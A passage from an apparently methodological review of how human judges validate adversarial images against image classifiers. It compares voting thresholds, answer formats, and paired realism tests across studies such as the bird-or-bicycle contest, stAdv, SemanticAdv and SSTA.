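With five judges and p at 0.7, a majority rule accepts the image 83.7% of the time and a unanimity rule accepts it 16.8% of the time. Two studies with identical votes could therefore report validity rates 67 percentage points apart. That is about as wide as the gap gets for five judges at any p, and it narrows to 40 points when p is 0.9 and 5 points when p is 0.99. The choice of threshold therefore matters most for images that are fairly clear but not obvious.

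As the number of judges grows, a majority vote becomes a better guide to what most people see. Its acceptance rate rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below it. Under unanimity, acceptance falls towards zero for any p below 1. To have a 90% chance of unanimous acceptance, an image needs a p of 0.965 with three judges but 0.988 with nine. "All judges agreed" therefore means little unless the study also gives the number of judges. Brown and colleagues specified only a minimum of three, so two equally clear images could have had different chances of acceptance.

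In the top row, where only 30% of people would see the intended object, a majority vote among three judges still accepts the image more than a fifth of the time. Requiring all three to agree reduces that to less than 3%.

### Careless judges and shared mistakes

If one answer in 20 is a careless rejection, a majority vote of five judges would wrongly reject an unmistakable bird about once in 900 cases. Requiring all five to accept it would raise that to 23% of cases, because a single rejection is enough to exclude the image. Under this rule, one person who rejects a tenth of all images at random also removes a tenth of the good images they see, however careful the other judges are.

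Allowing one dissenting vote solves most of this problem. If four of five judges are enough, the bird fails only 2.3% of the time. But a picture with p = 0.3 then passes 3.1% of the time instead of 0.2%, which could easily be acceptable in an attack paper but probably not in a contest. Brown and colleagues kept unanimity and relied on other safeguards. They planned to monitor the judges' responses continuously, which could have exposed a judge who was often the only one to object.

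All of these figures depend on votes being independent, which real votes are not. Suppose p is 0.95 for half of the images and 0.45 for the other half, so the average is still 0.7. A majority of five now accepts 70% of the images and unanimity 40%, so the gap shrinks from 67 points to 31. If all five workers always gave the same answer as each other, the two rules would give identical results. Song and colleagues' votes fit this pattern. Their majority rate for handwritten digits was 85.2%. If the votes had been independent and the images equally clear, all five workers would have agreed on only about 18% of the images, but they agreed on more than 40%.

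When judges share mistakes, a unanimity rule rejects fewer good images but accepts more bad ones. If 2% of unsuitable images mislead every judge, and each judge independently accepts the rest 10% of the time, three unanimous judges accept 2.1% of unsuitable images and nine accept 2.0%. Adding judges can't bring the rate below the 2% that mislead everyone. If each judge made just as many mistakes but all of them were independent, three judges would accept less than 0.2%. In the bird-or-bicycle task, a photograph of a lifelike decoy duck might mislead everyone. It breaks the rule against sculptures, but all the judges could mistake it for a live bird.

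### What became of the contest

Brown and colleagues began with a warm-up that tested classifiers against three fixed attacks. These attacks made small pixel changes to photographs or rotated and shifted them. The organisers reused the original labels, so no judges had to view the altered images. The full contest would begin once somebody had conclusively beaten all three attacks. The organisers' scoreboard lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato with 100% accuracy against every attack when the classifier may abstain on a fifth of the images.

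In April 2020 the organisers were still checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A listing updated in December 2025 shows that the contest code Brown and colleagues published last changed in September 2020. The human-judged phase apparently never ran. People did use the unanimity rule to select the dataset's ordinary photographs, but there are no figures for how many attacking images would have passed it or how often defenders would have won an appeal.

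The perfect score is also weak evidence that the problem was ready for the harder phase. Brown and colleagues showed that a trivial defense, adding random noise to the image and hiding the classifier's confidence, could stop both pixel attacks without making the classifier any more reliable. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still consider robustness to small pixel changes largely unsolved. Their coauthor Nicholas Carlini also worked on the contest proposal.

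### Scoring altered photographs in 2021

A later competition did reach its human-judged stage. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) describe how teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers they could not inspect. Software scored the first two stages. The finalists then handed over their programs, and the organisers ran each one on 5,000 photographs they had kept private. People scored only the altered images that fooled the classifier, and their scores alone decided the final ranking.

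Judges saw the altered photograph together with the original. Five people judged each pair, though Chen and colleagues don't give the total number of judges. They decided by majority whether the meaning of the picture had changed, which set a meaning score S_s of 0 if it had and 1 if it had not. Five people also rated the quality of the altered image on five levels, and the average became S_q. A team's final score was

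Σ S_s × S_q / 5,

added up over all the images that fooled the classifier. The maximum was 5,000, one point for each photograph. As printed, the quality scale runs from 1 for the best images to 5 for those in which people can barely identify the object, and with this formula the worst images would earn the most points. The organisers must have reversed the scale before using it, since they treat a higher average as better.

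The formula let a team make up for a lower success rate with better-looking images. Advers, the fourth-place team, fooled the classifier on 95.48% of the photographs but scored 1,816 points, an average of 1.90 out of 5 for each successful image. The winning team, AdvRandom, scored 2,210 points with an average of 2.85, which implies a success rate of about 78%.

These averages combine validity with image quality, because an image whose meaning had changed counts as zero, so they aren't validity rates. AdvRandom's 2.85 could mean that every successful image kept its meaning but looked mediocre, or that 57% kept their meaning and looked perfect while the other 43% changed meaning. Chen and colleagues do not report the meaning votes separately, so readers can infer only that the winners' validity rate was at least 57%.

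Mistakes by the judges mattered much less than they would have in the bird-or-bicycle contest. Wrongly accepting an image added at most one point to a team's total, and 96 points separated the winners from the runners-up. But only 11 points separated fourth place from fifth, so a few mistakes could have decided that order. An image that people could not recognise at a glance still earned part of a point if the majority thought its meaning was unchanged. Judges saw the original photograph beside it, which would have made them more likely to think so, since someone who already knows that a picture shows a lizard can find the lizard under a lot of noise.

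Showing judges the original image also rewarded attackers for staying close to it, and the top quality level went to images that were basically consistent with the original. AdvRandom searched for the smallest pixel change that would work, an approach the winners later developed in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022). Three of the top five teams set an explicit limit on how far any pixel could change, although the rules did not require one. Rando and colleagues describe such limits as the field's substitute for visual similarity, and these teams apparently found that the limits also worked well as a substitute for the judges' opinion.

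## Restyled scenes: choosing a label from a short list

The judges in the 2021 competition could use the original photograph to make sense of a badly altered one. Workers who see only the altered image can get similar help from the list of answers. Someone who can't tell what a picture shows may still choose the right class by ruling out the others or by guessing. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Omid Poursaeed and four colleagues gave workers such a list and reported a validity rate of 99.2%.

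### Twelve classes and an "Other" button

Poursaeed and colleagues used Style-GAN, an image generator with "style" controls for a picture's overall look and "noise" controls for its fine detail. In a generated bedroom, the style controls can change the viewpoint, the furniture or the colours. The attack adjusted the controls in small steps until the classifier gave a wrong answer. This took about seven steps on average for style and four for noise when any wrong answer counted as success.

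The images came from 12 classes (ten kinds of scene, plus cars and cats) in LSUN, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each class had 200 style images and 200 noise images, for a total of 4,800. Three Mechanical Turk workers chose a label for each image from a list. The majority answer matched the intended label for 98.7% of the style images and 99.7% of the noise images, so about 31 style images and 7 noise images failed. Poursaeed and colleagues explain that the coarser style changes made a few images unrecognisable or led workers to the wrong class, but don't say how many failures were of each kind.

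Workers could choose "Other" for images that they thought did not belong to any specific class. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) repeats the description and the figures but omits the sentence about "Other", so readers could easily mistake the task for a forced choice. Neither paper gives the number of labels on the page. The natural reading is that workers saw all twelve plus "Other", but they may have seen only the ten scene labels when they judged a scene, or an even shorter list.

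The high rate is probably due in part to the generator. Poursaeed and colleagues appear to have trained a separate generator for each class, and one trained only on bedrooms is unlikely to produce a kitchen. By contrast, Song and colleagues' generator had to produce any of ten digits on request. Without a class vote on unaltered images, it is hard to say how many of the 38 failures the attack caused. In Song and colleagues' check on ordinary digits, the majority vote was wrong 0.4% of the time, so workers' mistakes alone might explain the noise images' 0.3% failure rate.

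### Real or generated?

In a second test, workers judged whether images were real or generated. Poursaeed and colleagues added 2,400 real photographs and 2,400 unaltered generated images. Workers called 74.7% of the unaltered generated images real, compared with 74.3% of the noise images and 70.8% of the style images. With 2,400 images in each group, the 0.4-point gap for noise could easily be chance. The 3.9-point gap for style is about three standard errors, so restyling probably made the images look slightly less real, although nearly all of them kept their class.

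The paper does not report how often workers called the real photographs real, and the other figures mean little without that rate. A rate of 76% would mean workers could hardly tell real images from generated ones, while 95% would mean they were spotting many of the generated ones. The paper's claim that its adversarial images look "indistinguishable from natural images" therefore goes further than the test supports. The test shows only that the attack reduced realism only slightly beyond whatever the generator had already lost.

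### How much guessing adds

Suppose that a viewer recognises a share k of the images and guesses at random among m labels for the rest. The share of answers that match the intended label is then

r = k + (1 − k)/m.

If k is 60%, a list of two labels gives a rate of 80% and a list of twelve gives 63%. A majority vote can reduce the effect of guessing, because guessers must also agree. The table shows the rates when k is 60% and no one can recognise the other images.

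| Labels on the list | One worker (%) | Majority of three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| 12 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
| 48 | 60.8 | 60.1 |

Voting does not correct for guessing between two labels, because the majority of three people guessing at random will still choose the correct label half the time. With twelve labels, a majority will choose the correct one only 2% of the time.

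Blind guessing can't explain Poursaeed and colleagues' result. Even if workers had seen only two labels and never pressed "Other", a rate of 99.2% would mean they recognised 98.4% of the images. Correcting for guessing matters more at lower rates. If Song and colleagues' workers had guessed whenever they didn't recognise an image, and never used the N/A button, the 91.1% for faces would fall to about 82%. That is below the 85% for digits, which the correction barely changes.

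A rejection option helps only if people use it. If a share s of the viewers who don't recognise an image choose "Other", the second term of the formula becomes (1 − k)(1 − s)/m. With two labels, k at 60% and half of these viewers choosing "Other", the rate falls from 80% to 70%. But someone who thinks a blurred room is "probably a kitchen" has no strong reason to choose "Other", which is meant for images that belong to no class.

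### Ruling out the other answers

Few people guess at random from the whole list. If a viewer can rule out all but c of the labels, c replaces m in the formula. LSUN's ten scenes consist of seven kinds of indoor room and three outdoor structures (bridges, churches and towers). A viewer who sees a smeared interior can rule out the outdoor structures, the cars and the cats, which leaves seven labels. A viewer who sees a smeared patch of fur can rule out everything but "cat", even if they couldn't tell the animal from a fox, so the rate for such images could reach 100% whatever the value of k.

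The same list also includes classes that can be hard to tell apart, such as dining room and restaurant, or classroom and conference room. Near-perfect agreement on those classes would be strong evidence. Poursaeed and colleagues don't give rates for individual classes, but with only 38 failures among 4,800 images, most classes must have had few failures.

It also matters whether workers could choose the classifier's wrong label. For scenes they probably could, because the attacked classifier had only the same ten scene classes. For cars and cats, Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If it labeled a restyled cat a fox, workers who also saw a fox could report that only by choosing "Other". This limitation affects 800 of the 4,800 images.

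### Nonsense patterns with two labels or 48

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, the psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2019) measured how much the answer format matters, using images that are much harder to recognise. They took 48 "fooling" images, patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had developed until AlexNet, a well-known classifier, classified them as familiar objects. The researchers who made such images had called some of them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". For each experiment, Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk, told them that a machine had named the images, and asked them to work out which name it had given.

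In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and the label of another image in the set. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images. In the second, the alternative was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob that it labeled a bagel. In the third, people chose from all 48 labels. In a variant of the third, the story about the machine was left out, and people answered the question "What is this?" using the same 48 labels.

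In Zhou and Firestone's 48-label experiments, 88% of participants in the first version and 90% in the second agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people chose the machine's label for only about 10% of the images. Both findings are correct, because chance is one match in 48, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people in the two versions matched the machine on even half of the images.

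In his signed review of the paper, Firestone compared the two measures to judging a diet by how many dieters lose any weight and by how much they lose on average. The count is a fair way to answer a claim that the diet never works. For label preservation, the average is the relevant measure, because a validity rate is a proportion of images, not of people.

### The same number of labels, with better alternatives

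Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial features, such as colour, to rule out labels. To test this, they showed 200 people ten of the 48 images, with four labels to choose from for each. Half of the participants saw the machine's label with three random labels from the set. The other half saw it with three labels the researchers had picked because they shared some visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the machine called a volcano, these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

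Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%. The table compares these results with Zhou and Firestone's, using Dujmović and colleagues' averages. The last column shows k, calculated from the guessing formula, which is the share of images people would have had to recognise to produce that agreement if they guessed blindly at the rest.

| Answers offered | Agreement with machine (%) | Chance (%) | Implied k (%) |
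|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and one random label | 74.2 | 50 | 48.4 |
| Machine's first and second choices | 61.6 | 50 | 23.2 |
| All 48 labels, "think like a machine" | 10.1 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Four labels, random alternatives (ten images) | 49.8 | 25 | 33.1 |
| Four labels, competing alternatives (ten images) | 28.5 | 25 | 4.7 |

If people either recognised an image or guessed, as the formula assumes, the share they recognised, k, would be the same whenever they saw the same images. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, it falls from 48% with two labels to 8% with 48 labels. If k were really 8%, people would have scored 54% with two labels, but they scored 74%. They probably gained most of the extra 20 points by ruling out a poor alternative. Some of the gap may come from the difficulty of searching a long list, since Firestone points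 out in his review that participants often answered within a few seconds, too fast to have read all 48 labels.

That explanation doesn't apply to the two four-label conditions, where the lists were equally short. Replacing the alternatives removed most of the agreement. Dujmović and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 images that at least nine of ten classifiers labeled the same way, and agreement fell slightly below chance when the list contained competing alternatives. The guessing formula therefore corrects for the length of a list but not for alternatives that are easy to rule out.

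Firestone objected that the researchers had chosen the competing labels by eye and then found that other people saw the same resemblances. He also noted that 28.5% is still reliably above chance, and that Zhou and Firestone had already shown a drop with closer alternatives. These points support the modest claim that the images are not totally unrecognisable. They are less useful for establishing an image's true label, because the intended label must then be the best description, not just better than a random one. Hand-picked alternatives are a reasonable test of that. Anyone who sees a clear photograph of a volcano will reject "table lamp", so the harder list barely lowers accuracy on a recognisable image. The test would be unfair only if an alternative were also correct, such as "mountain".

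### The case for forced choice

People can often perceive more than they can put into words. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied "adversarial speech", distorted recordings that a speech-recognition program recognizes as commands. In earlier tests, nobody could write down the hidden messages, and the researchers who made the recordings had concluded that people could not understand them.

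Lepori and Firestone ran five experiments with 100 people each. In one set-up, listeners heard a distorted phrase played forwards and the same recording played backwards, and had to say which contained English. The two recordings matched in length, pitch and loudness, so listeners could only tell them apart by the pattern of speech. In other experiments, people supplied the last word of a familiar saying or solved a simple sum heard in distorted form. They succeeded at all of these tasks although they could not easily transcribe the recordings, so a test based on transcription alone had missed this ability.

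Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), points out that a classifier must choose from a fixed list, while people can usually give any answer they like. Giving both the same kind of task is a fairer way to compare what they perceive. Forced choice also doesn't create agreement where there is nothing to see. Dujmović and colleagues made new images resembling television static and asked people which of three contained a named object. People performed at chance overall and did not do reliably better on any single image.

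A score above chance shows that people perceived something relevant, but not that they recognised the object. Zhou and Firestone think their participants probably couldn't have identified the objects without some idea of the possible labels. They distinguish looking like a thing from looking as if it is that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A study of label preservation has to establish that people take the object to be what its label says, and a sensitive test of resemblance alone can make an attack look better than it is.

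The choice between formats also depends on what people would know in practice. Zhou and Firestone mention a driver looking at an altered speed-limit sign, who already knows that it shows a number and which numbers are plausible. A short list of labels is realistic in that case, but not for someone scrolling through unfamiliar photographs without a set of likely answers in mind.

### Images that are meant to stay recognisable

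The size of these effects does not carry over to restyled bedrooms. Zhou and Firestone's participants saw patterns with no true class and had to identify the machine's label, while workers in an attack study usually see a real or realistic object and have to identify its ordinary name. When people can name nearly every image without help, a list can barely improve their accuracy. The lesson still applies to images that the attack has damaged, because guessing and elimination are most likely to help with those, and a stronger attack damages more images.

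A short list can therefore hide differences between attacks. Suppose that people recognise 95% of one attack's images and 60% of another's. With a single worker guessing blindly between two labels, the reported rates would be 97.5% and 80%, half the true gap of 35 points. With twelve labels, the gap would be 32 points. (A yes-or-no question about one stated label has just two answers as well, though people may favour one of them.)

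Three of Zhou and Firestone's other experiments used digits, photographs and 3D objects that were still recognizable. In one example, an attack added a small patch to the corner of a photograph of a subway train, and a classifier labeled the result a milk can. People had to choose between "milk can" and another wrong label from the set. Across such photographs, they picked the machine's label 73% of the time. Because the right answer wasn't an option, the experiment didn't measure what they would have called the pictures. The result shows that a list without the obvious answer can produce a clear preference for a label that hardly anyone would volunteer.

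Forced choice can pick up even weaker traces. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), participants viewed two nearly identical versions of an image for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The alterations biased their choices. But someone can judge one of two versions of a dog photograph to be slightly more cat-like when both still show a dog, so that choice would be a poor reason to reject the label "dog". Picking "volcano" over "pinwheel" is likewise a poor reason to accept the label "volcano".

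### The cost of free labeling

Free labeling, in which workers name the object in their own words, removes the help that a list gives, but researchers then have to decide which words count as which class. If three workers call the same piece of furniture a couch, a sofa and a settee, they agree, but a program that compares exact words would find no majority. For a generated bedroom, "hotel room" is probably correct and "room" is probably too vague, since it fits all seven of LSUN's indoor classes. Researchers need rules for such cases, preferably written before they see the answers, because a lenient rule adopted afterwards can raise the validity rate as easily as a short list can.

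People also name things at different levels of detail. Many would call a photograph of a beagle a dog, which is true but less specific than ImageNet's label. Whether "dog" is good enough depends on the classifier's mistake. It is enough to rule out "teapot" but not "basset hound", since a basset hound is also a dog. One workable rule is to accept a name if it is true of the intended class and false of the classifier's answer, though the same word would then be accepted for some images and rejected for others.

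Participants may also avoid a listed label because they don't know the term. One of Dujmović and colleagues' experiments included the ImageNet label "lesser panda", which participants were reluctant to use. Firestone pointed out in his review that they may not have known what a lesser panda is, and might have chosen "red panda", another name for the same animal, more often. With free labeling, participants can use whichever name they know.

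Having other workers name the unaltered images removes much of the difficulty. If 30% of people write "beagle" and 60% write "dog" for the original, and the altered version gets the same answers in the same proportions, the alteration has probably not changed what people see. This comparison doesn't require a rule about how specific the names should be, although somebody still has to group synonyms and correct spelling. It does double the number of images to label. For generated images, the generator's unaltered output can replace the original, and Poursaeed and colleagues had already paid workers to look at 2,400 such images for their realism test.

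## Warped images: choosing the more realistic of a pair

Researchers can also show people the original image beside the altered one and ask which looks more realistic. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested the stAdv attack this way in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. The attack warps a picture, which may bend edges a little but adds no noise. It gives each pixel the colour of a slightly shifted point in the original, and searches for small, smooth shifts that make the classifier choose a particular wrong class.

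Xiao and colleagues altered 600 ImageNet-style photographs. In each trial, a Mechanical Turk worker saw an altered photograph and its original side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more "visually realistic" one. Each worker could complete at most 50 trials, and about five workers judged each pair. The 93 workers gave 2,740 judgments and chose the altered image 47.01% ± 1.96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if nobody could tell the images apart. Xiao and colleagues concluded that their images were "almost indistinguishable from natural images".

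### A test borrowed from colorization

The protocol comes from research on image synthesis. *Colorful Image Colorization* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) presents a program that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. A car that looks grey in the photograph could be red or blue, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original would penalise plausible colours. The researchers instead showed workers the original photograph and a recoloured version for one second each, then gave them unlimited time to say which one had fake colours.

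Workers began each session with ten practice pairs and learned whether they had been right. They then judged 40 test pairs without feedback, and nobody could take part twice. In one trial out of ten, the fake had colours copied from a random photograph. Workers caught 87% of these, which showed that most understood the task and were paying attention. The best version of the program fooled workers in 32% of trials.

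Xiao and colleagues say they followed this protocol, but they report no practice trials and no results from check pairs. They also asked which image was more realistic instead of which had fake colours. *PixColor* (2017), another colorization study, used the same one-second exposures but specified that the images appeared one after the other, which makes small differences harder to spot than when the images are side by side.

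Because of details like these, *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors* (2017), which reused the 2016 procedure, warned that its scores might not be comparable with earlier ones on an absolute scale. The test is therefore best suited to ranking methods within a single run. Xiao and colleagues tested only their own attack, so they could compare the 47% only with the ideal of 50%.

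Asking viewers to choose the more realistic of two images has an advantage over asking whether a single image is real. Some people are quick to call a picture fake and others are trusting, which is why Poursaeed and colleagues' 74.7% for generated images was hard to interpret without a figure for real photographs. With a pair, every viewer has to choose one image, so this difference doesn't affect the score.

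### What a score of 47% means

As in the calculation for Song and colleagues' pairs of digits, suppose that a viewer either detects the alteration, with probability d, and chooses the original, or else guesses. The probability of choosing the altered image is then

(1 − d)/2.

A score of 47.01% implies that d is about 6%. The reported interval runs from 45.05% to 48.97%, or a d of about 2% to 10%. It excludes 50%, so workers chose the original more often than they would have by guessing. If workers could not tell the two images apart and each image was equally likely to be on the left, 2,740 answers would produce a score this far from 50% less than once in 500 attempts.

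The 6% is a minimum, however, because the formula assumes that everyone who notices a difference prefers the original. Zhang and colleagues found pairs in which most workers took the recoloured photograph for the real one, often because the original had unusual colours. If viewers who notice a difference choose the altered image with probability q, the score becomes

dq + (1 − d)/2.

A score of 47% is then compatible with a d of 6% and a q of zero, but also with a d of 30% and a q of 40%. The second combination is plausible for warped images, because someone can see that a cup is rounder in one picture than in the other without knowing which shape the real cup had.

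The average also doesn't show how detection varied between images. Workers might have had a 6% chance of detecting each alteration, or 36 of the 600 alterations might have been obvious to everyone and the rest undetectable. With exactly five votes per pair, all five workers would choose the original in about 25 pairs in the first case and about 54 in the second. The votes on each pair could therefore distinguish the two cases, but Xiao and colleagues report only the overall average. An attacker who could inspect the images first would much prefer the second case, because the 36 obvious ones would be easy to discard.

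Careless answers are a particular problem for this test because they push the score towards 50%, the result the attack's designers hope for. In a vote on class, by contrast, random clicks usually lower the validity rate. If attentive workers detect a share d of the alterations and a share c of all answers are random, the test measures (1 − c)d instead of d. Zhang and colleagues' workers missed 13% of the randomly coloured photographs. If every attentive person could spot those, about 26% of the answers must have been guesses. The same share of guesses in Xiao and colleagues' study would mean that attentive workers detected about 8% of the alterations, not 6%.

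### Edited faces

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used nearly the same test for a face-editing attack. The attack changes one attribute of a face, such as hair colour or glasses, so that a face-verification program mistakes the person for someone else. Participants saw the original and the altered face in random order for two seconds, then chose the more "reasonably-looking" one. The main study collected 2,620 judgments from 77 participants and included a standard pixel attack for comparison.

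Qiu and colleagues used images that fooled the program at a strict setting, with a false-match rate below one in 10,000. Participants chose SemanticAdv's images in 39.14% of trials and the pixel attack's images in 30.27%. In another test at a looser setting, with a false-match rate of one in 1,000, participants chose SemanticAdv's images in 45.42% of trials. The table converts these percentages, and those from the other two studies, into detection rates.

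| Altered images | Chosen over the original (%) | Implied d (%) |
|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 47.0 | 6 |
| SemanticAdv, looser setting | 45.4 | 9 |
| SemanticAdv, strict setting | 39.1 | 22 |
| Pixel attack on faces, strict setting | 30.3 | 39 |
| Zhang and colleagues' best colorization | 32.3 | 35 |
| Colours from a random photograph | 13.0 | 74 |

The 39.14% figure implies that participants detected the alteration in at least a fifth of the pairs, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as close to random guessing. Their comparison with the pixel attack is more convincing, because both attacks went through the same test and the gap of nearly nine points is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between the two settings also shows how much the score depends on the attack's strength. To pass a stricter check, the altered face must match the other person more closely, which requires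 a larger change.

The margins of error are less reliable. Qiu and colleagues give ±1.96% for all three of their scores, and Xiao and colleagues give the same margin for theirs. Margins normally depend on the score and the number of judgments, so four identical ones are unlikely. The multiplier that turns a standard error into a 95% interval is also 1.96, and someone may have reported the multiplier by mistake. If the 2,620 judgments in the main face study were split evenly between the two attacks, its margins should be about 2.6 and 2.5 points. For stAdv, the margin should be about 1.9 points if the judgments were independent, so its interval still excludes 50%.

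### No question about class

None of these participants said what the images showed, so a score near 50% alone is not evidence that an attack preserved the label. If an attack turned a lemon into an equally realistic lime, the lime would also score about 50%.

The warping is unlikely to have changed what people would call the objects in Xiao and colleagues' photographs. The warps were small, and in the printed examples, a strawberry or a jeep still looks like one. If people can hardly tell an altered photograph from its original, they would almost certainly give both the same name. This holds only if the two images look the same, which the realism question doesn't test directly, and if the original has a clear label.

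The argument also applies only to the images tested. Xiao and colleagues attacked MNIST digits too, with success rates above 99.9%, and wrote that the results clearly still belonged to the original class, but they didn't ask workers to check. Digits are a harder case than photographs, since a warp that closes the open top of a 4 can make it look like a 9, and the result could still look natural enough to pass a realism test.

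In Qiu and colleagues' study, the "class" is a person's identity. They chose 17 attributes they thought would preserve identity, mostly facial expressions and hair colours. But the attack also moves the face towards whatever the program associates with somebody else. Participants could find an altered face entirely natural but think it belonged to a stranger, so the relevant question is whether people think the two pictures show the same person.

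A low realism score also doesn't show that the label has changed, since the red lizard looks unrealistic but is still a lizard. Later colour attacks used the same paired protocol, so their realism scores don't show whether the label changed either.

### The same attack with 100 seconds to look

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested stAdv again in *SSTA* and got a very different result. The paper presents a rival attack, also called SSTA, which warps only the most prominent part of an image. More than 20 participants compared altered versions of 50 ImageNet photographs with the originals and gave over 1,000 answers. The original always appeared on the left, with one or more altered versions or an unaltered copy on the right. Participants had 100 seconds for each image and could zoom in freely before saying whether the images on the right were the same as the original.

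Participants picked out more than 90% of the stAdv images. The table shows this result beside those for SSTA and two other attacks. It also includes LPIPS, a computed distance that uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. (According to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), limits on LPIPS closely approximate the limits of what people can notice.)

| Attack | Judged different from the original (%) | LPIPS distance |
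|---|---|---|
| stAdv | over 90 | 0.1595 |
| AdvDrop | over 55 | 0.0956 |
| Chroma-Shift | over 30 | 0.0135 |
| SSTA | 11 | 0.0038 |

The participants accepted 89% of SSTA's images as unmodified, so they weren't answering "different" every time. Even if all of their objections to SSTA's images were false alarms, and they made false alarms equally often elsewhere, they must have detected about 89% of the stAdv alterations. Xiao and colleagues' result implied a detection rate of at least 6%. Careless workers alone could not explain that gap, because about 93% of the answers in Xiao and colleagues' study would have to be random.

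The question participants were asked may matter as much as the extra 98 seconds. Participants in the later study knew which image was the original and only had to notice a difference, while workers in the earlier one had to decide which of two images looked more realistic without being told which was the original. In principle, this change could account for the whole gap. If Xiao and colleagues' workers had noticed a difference in 90% of pairs but chosen the altered image in 47% of those, the score would still have been 47%.

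The images also differed. Xiao and colleagues attacked the Inception-v3 classifier with images 299 pixels wide and searched for settings that fooled it with the least deformation. Liu and colleagues shrank the photographs to 224 pixels and attacked five other classifiers. They don't say how they tuned stAdv, and a less careful search could easily have produced larger warps. Their stAdv images had 42 times the LPIPS distance of their SSTA images, and the four attacks rank in the same order by LPIPS as by how often people detected them. Without an LPIPS figure for Xiao and colleagues' 2018 images, we can't tell whether Liu and colleagues' versions were more distorted.

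The first study used 93 paid online workers, while the second used a much smaller group whose recruitment isn't described. Participants in the second study could also see several altered versions at once. A heavily warped image might make a mildly altered one look unaltered, which would help SSTA and hurt stAdv.

Both teams had an interest in the outcome. Xiao and colleagues wanted a score close to 50%, and Liu and colleagues' attack looked better if people spotted the changes made by rival attacks. SSTA's own result shows that the later test could be passed, but researchers have little incentive to make a competing attack perform as well as it can. The two tests probably measured different things. When people looked briefly at two unlabeled pictures, they chose the original only slightly more often than stAdv's image. When they could study the original and knew what to look for, they found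 most of the warps in Liu and colleagues' version of the attack. The 2018 score therefore doesn't support the claim that the changes are imperceptible under close inspection.

Liu and colleagues also say that the alterations they tested did not stop people from correctly identifying the objects. This is plausible, but the study did not measure it, because participants only judged whether the images were the same.

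### What exposure time does to each question

Xiao and colleagues showed workers the images for two seconds (the exposure time), then gave them unlimited time to answer from memory. The extra time couldn't help workers recall details they hadn't looked at. To spot a small warp, a viewer may need to look back and forth between matching parts of the two images, and two seconds allows only a few such comparisons.

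The clearest evidence that the necessary time depends on the image comes from *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for image generators. Workers saw one image at a time and said whether it was real or generated. In the timed version, each image appeared for between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, followed by patches of noise that stopped viewers from processing an afterimage. The exposure got shorter after correct answers and longer after mistakes, until it settled near the shortest time at which the worker could still reach, in theory, 75% accuracy.

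For small celebrity faces from two weaker generators, the exposure fell to about 100 milliseconds, the shortest the test allowed. Faces from two better generators needed 364 and 439 milliseconds. Subtler faults therefore take longer to find than crude ones, which are visible almost at once. A slight warp in an otherwise real photograph may be even harder to find, so even two seconds could be too short.

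Zhou and colleagues also ran an untimed version with different workers. The table shows that both versions ranked two variants of a generator of larger faces in the same order.

| Generator variant | Time needed (milliseconds) | Errors without a time limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, restricted to more typical faces | 363 | 27.6 |
| StyleGAN, unrestricted | 241 | 19.0 |

The rankings agreed for the small faces as well, so a time limit doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between methods. The times are harder to interpret. With unlimited time, workers judging an equal mix of small real faces and fakes from the best generator got 50.7% wrong, no better than chance. Yet workers in the timed version supposedly needed only 439 milliseconds to tell the same generator's faces from real ones. The timed workers received feedback after every answer and saw several hundred images, so they may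 have learned what to look for. Whatever the reason, these results can't be used to calculate how much a two-second limit raised stAdv's score.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by noise patterns, then asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. With such short exposures, participants made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, and they made more on photographs with pixel changes that pushed classifiers towards the other class. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs.

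Lower image quality could have caused some of these errors. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each pattern of pixel changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, so that the amount of noise stayed the same but the pattern no longer lined up with the picture. People were more accurate on these images than on the adversarial ones. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attack's target class more often than chance, but the effect was reliable only when they answered quickly.

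Elsayed and colleagues say that people without a time limit would generally still see the original class. Their evidence is informal. They invite readers to look at the pictures, and emailed 13 participants about one altered spider image that people had often mistaken for a snake when they saw it briefly. The experiment shows that attacks can change class judgments during very short exposures, but it doesn't measure how the effect fades with more time.

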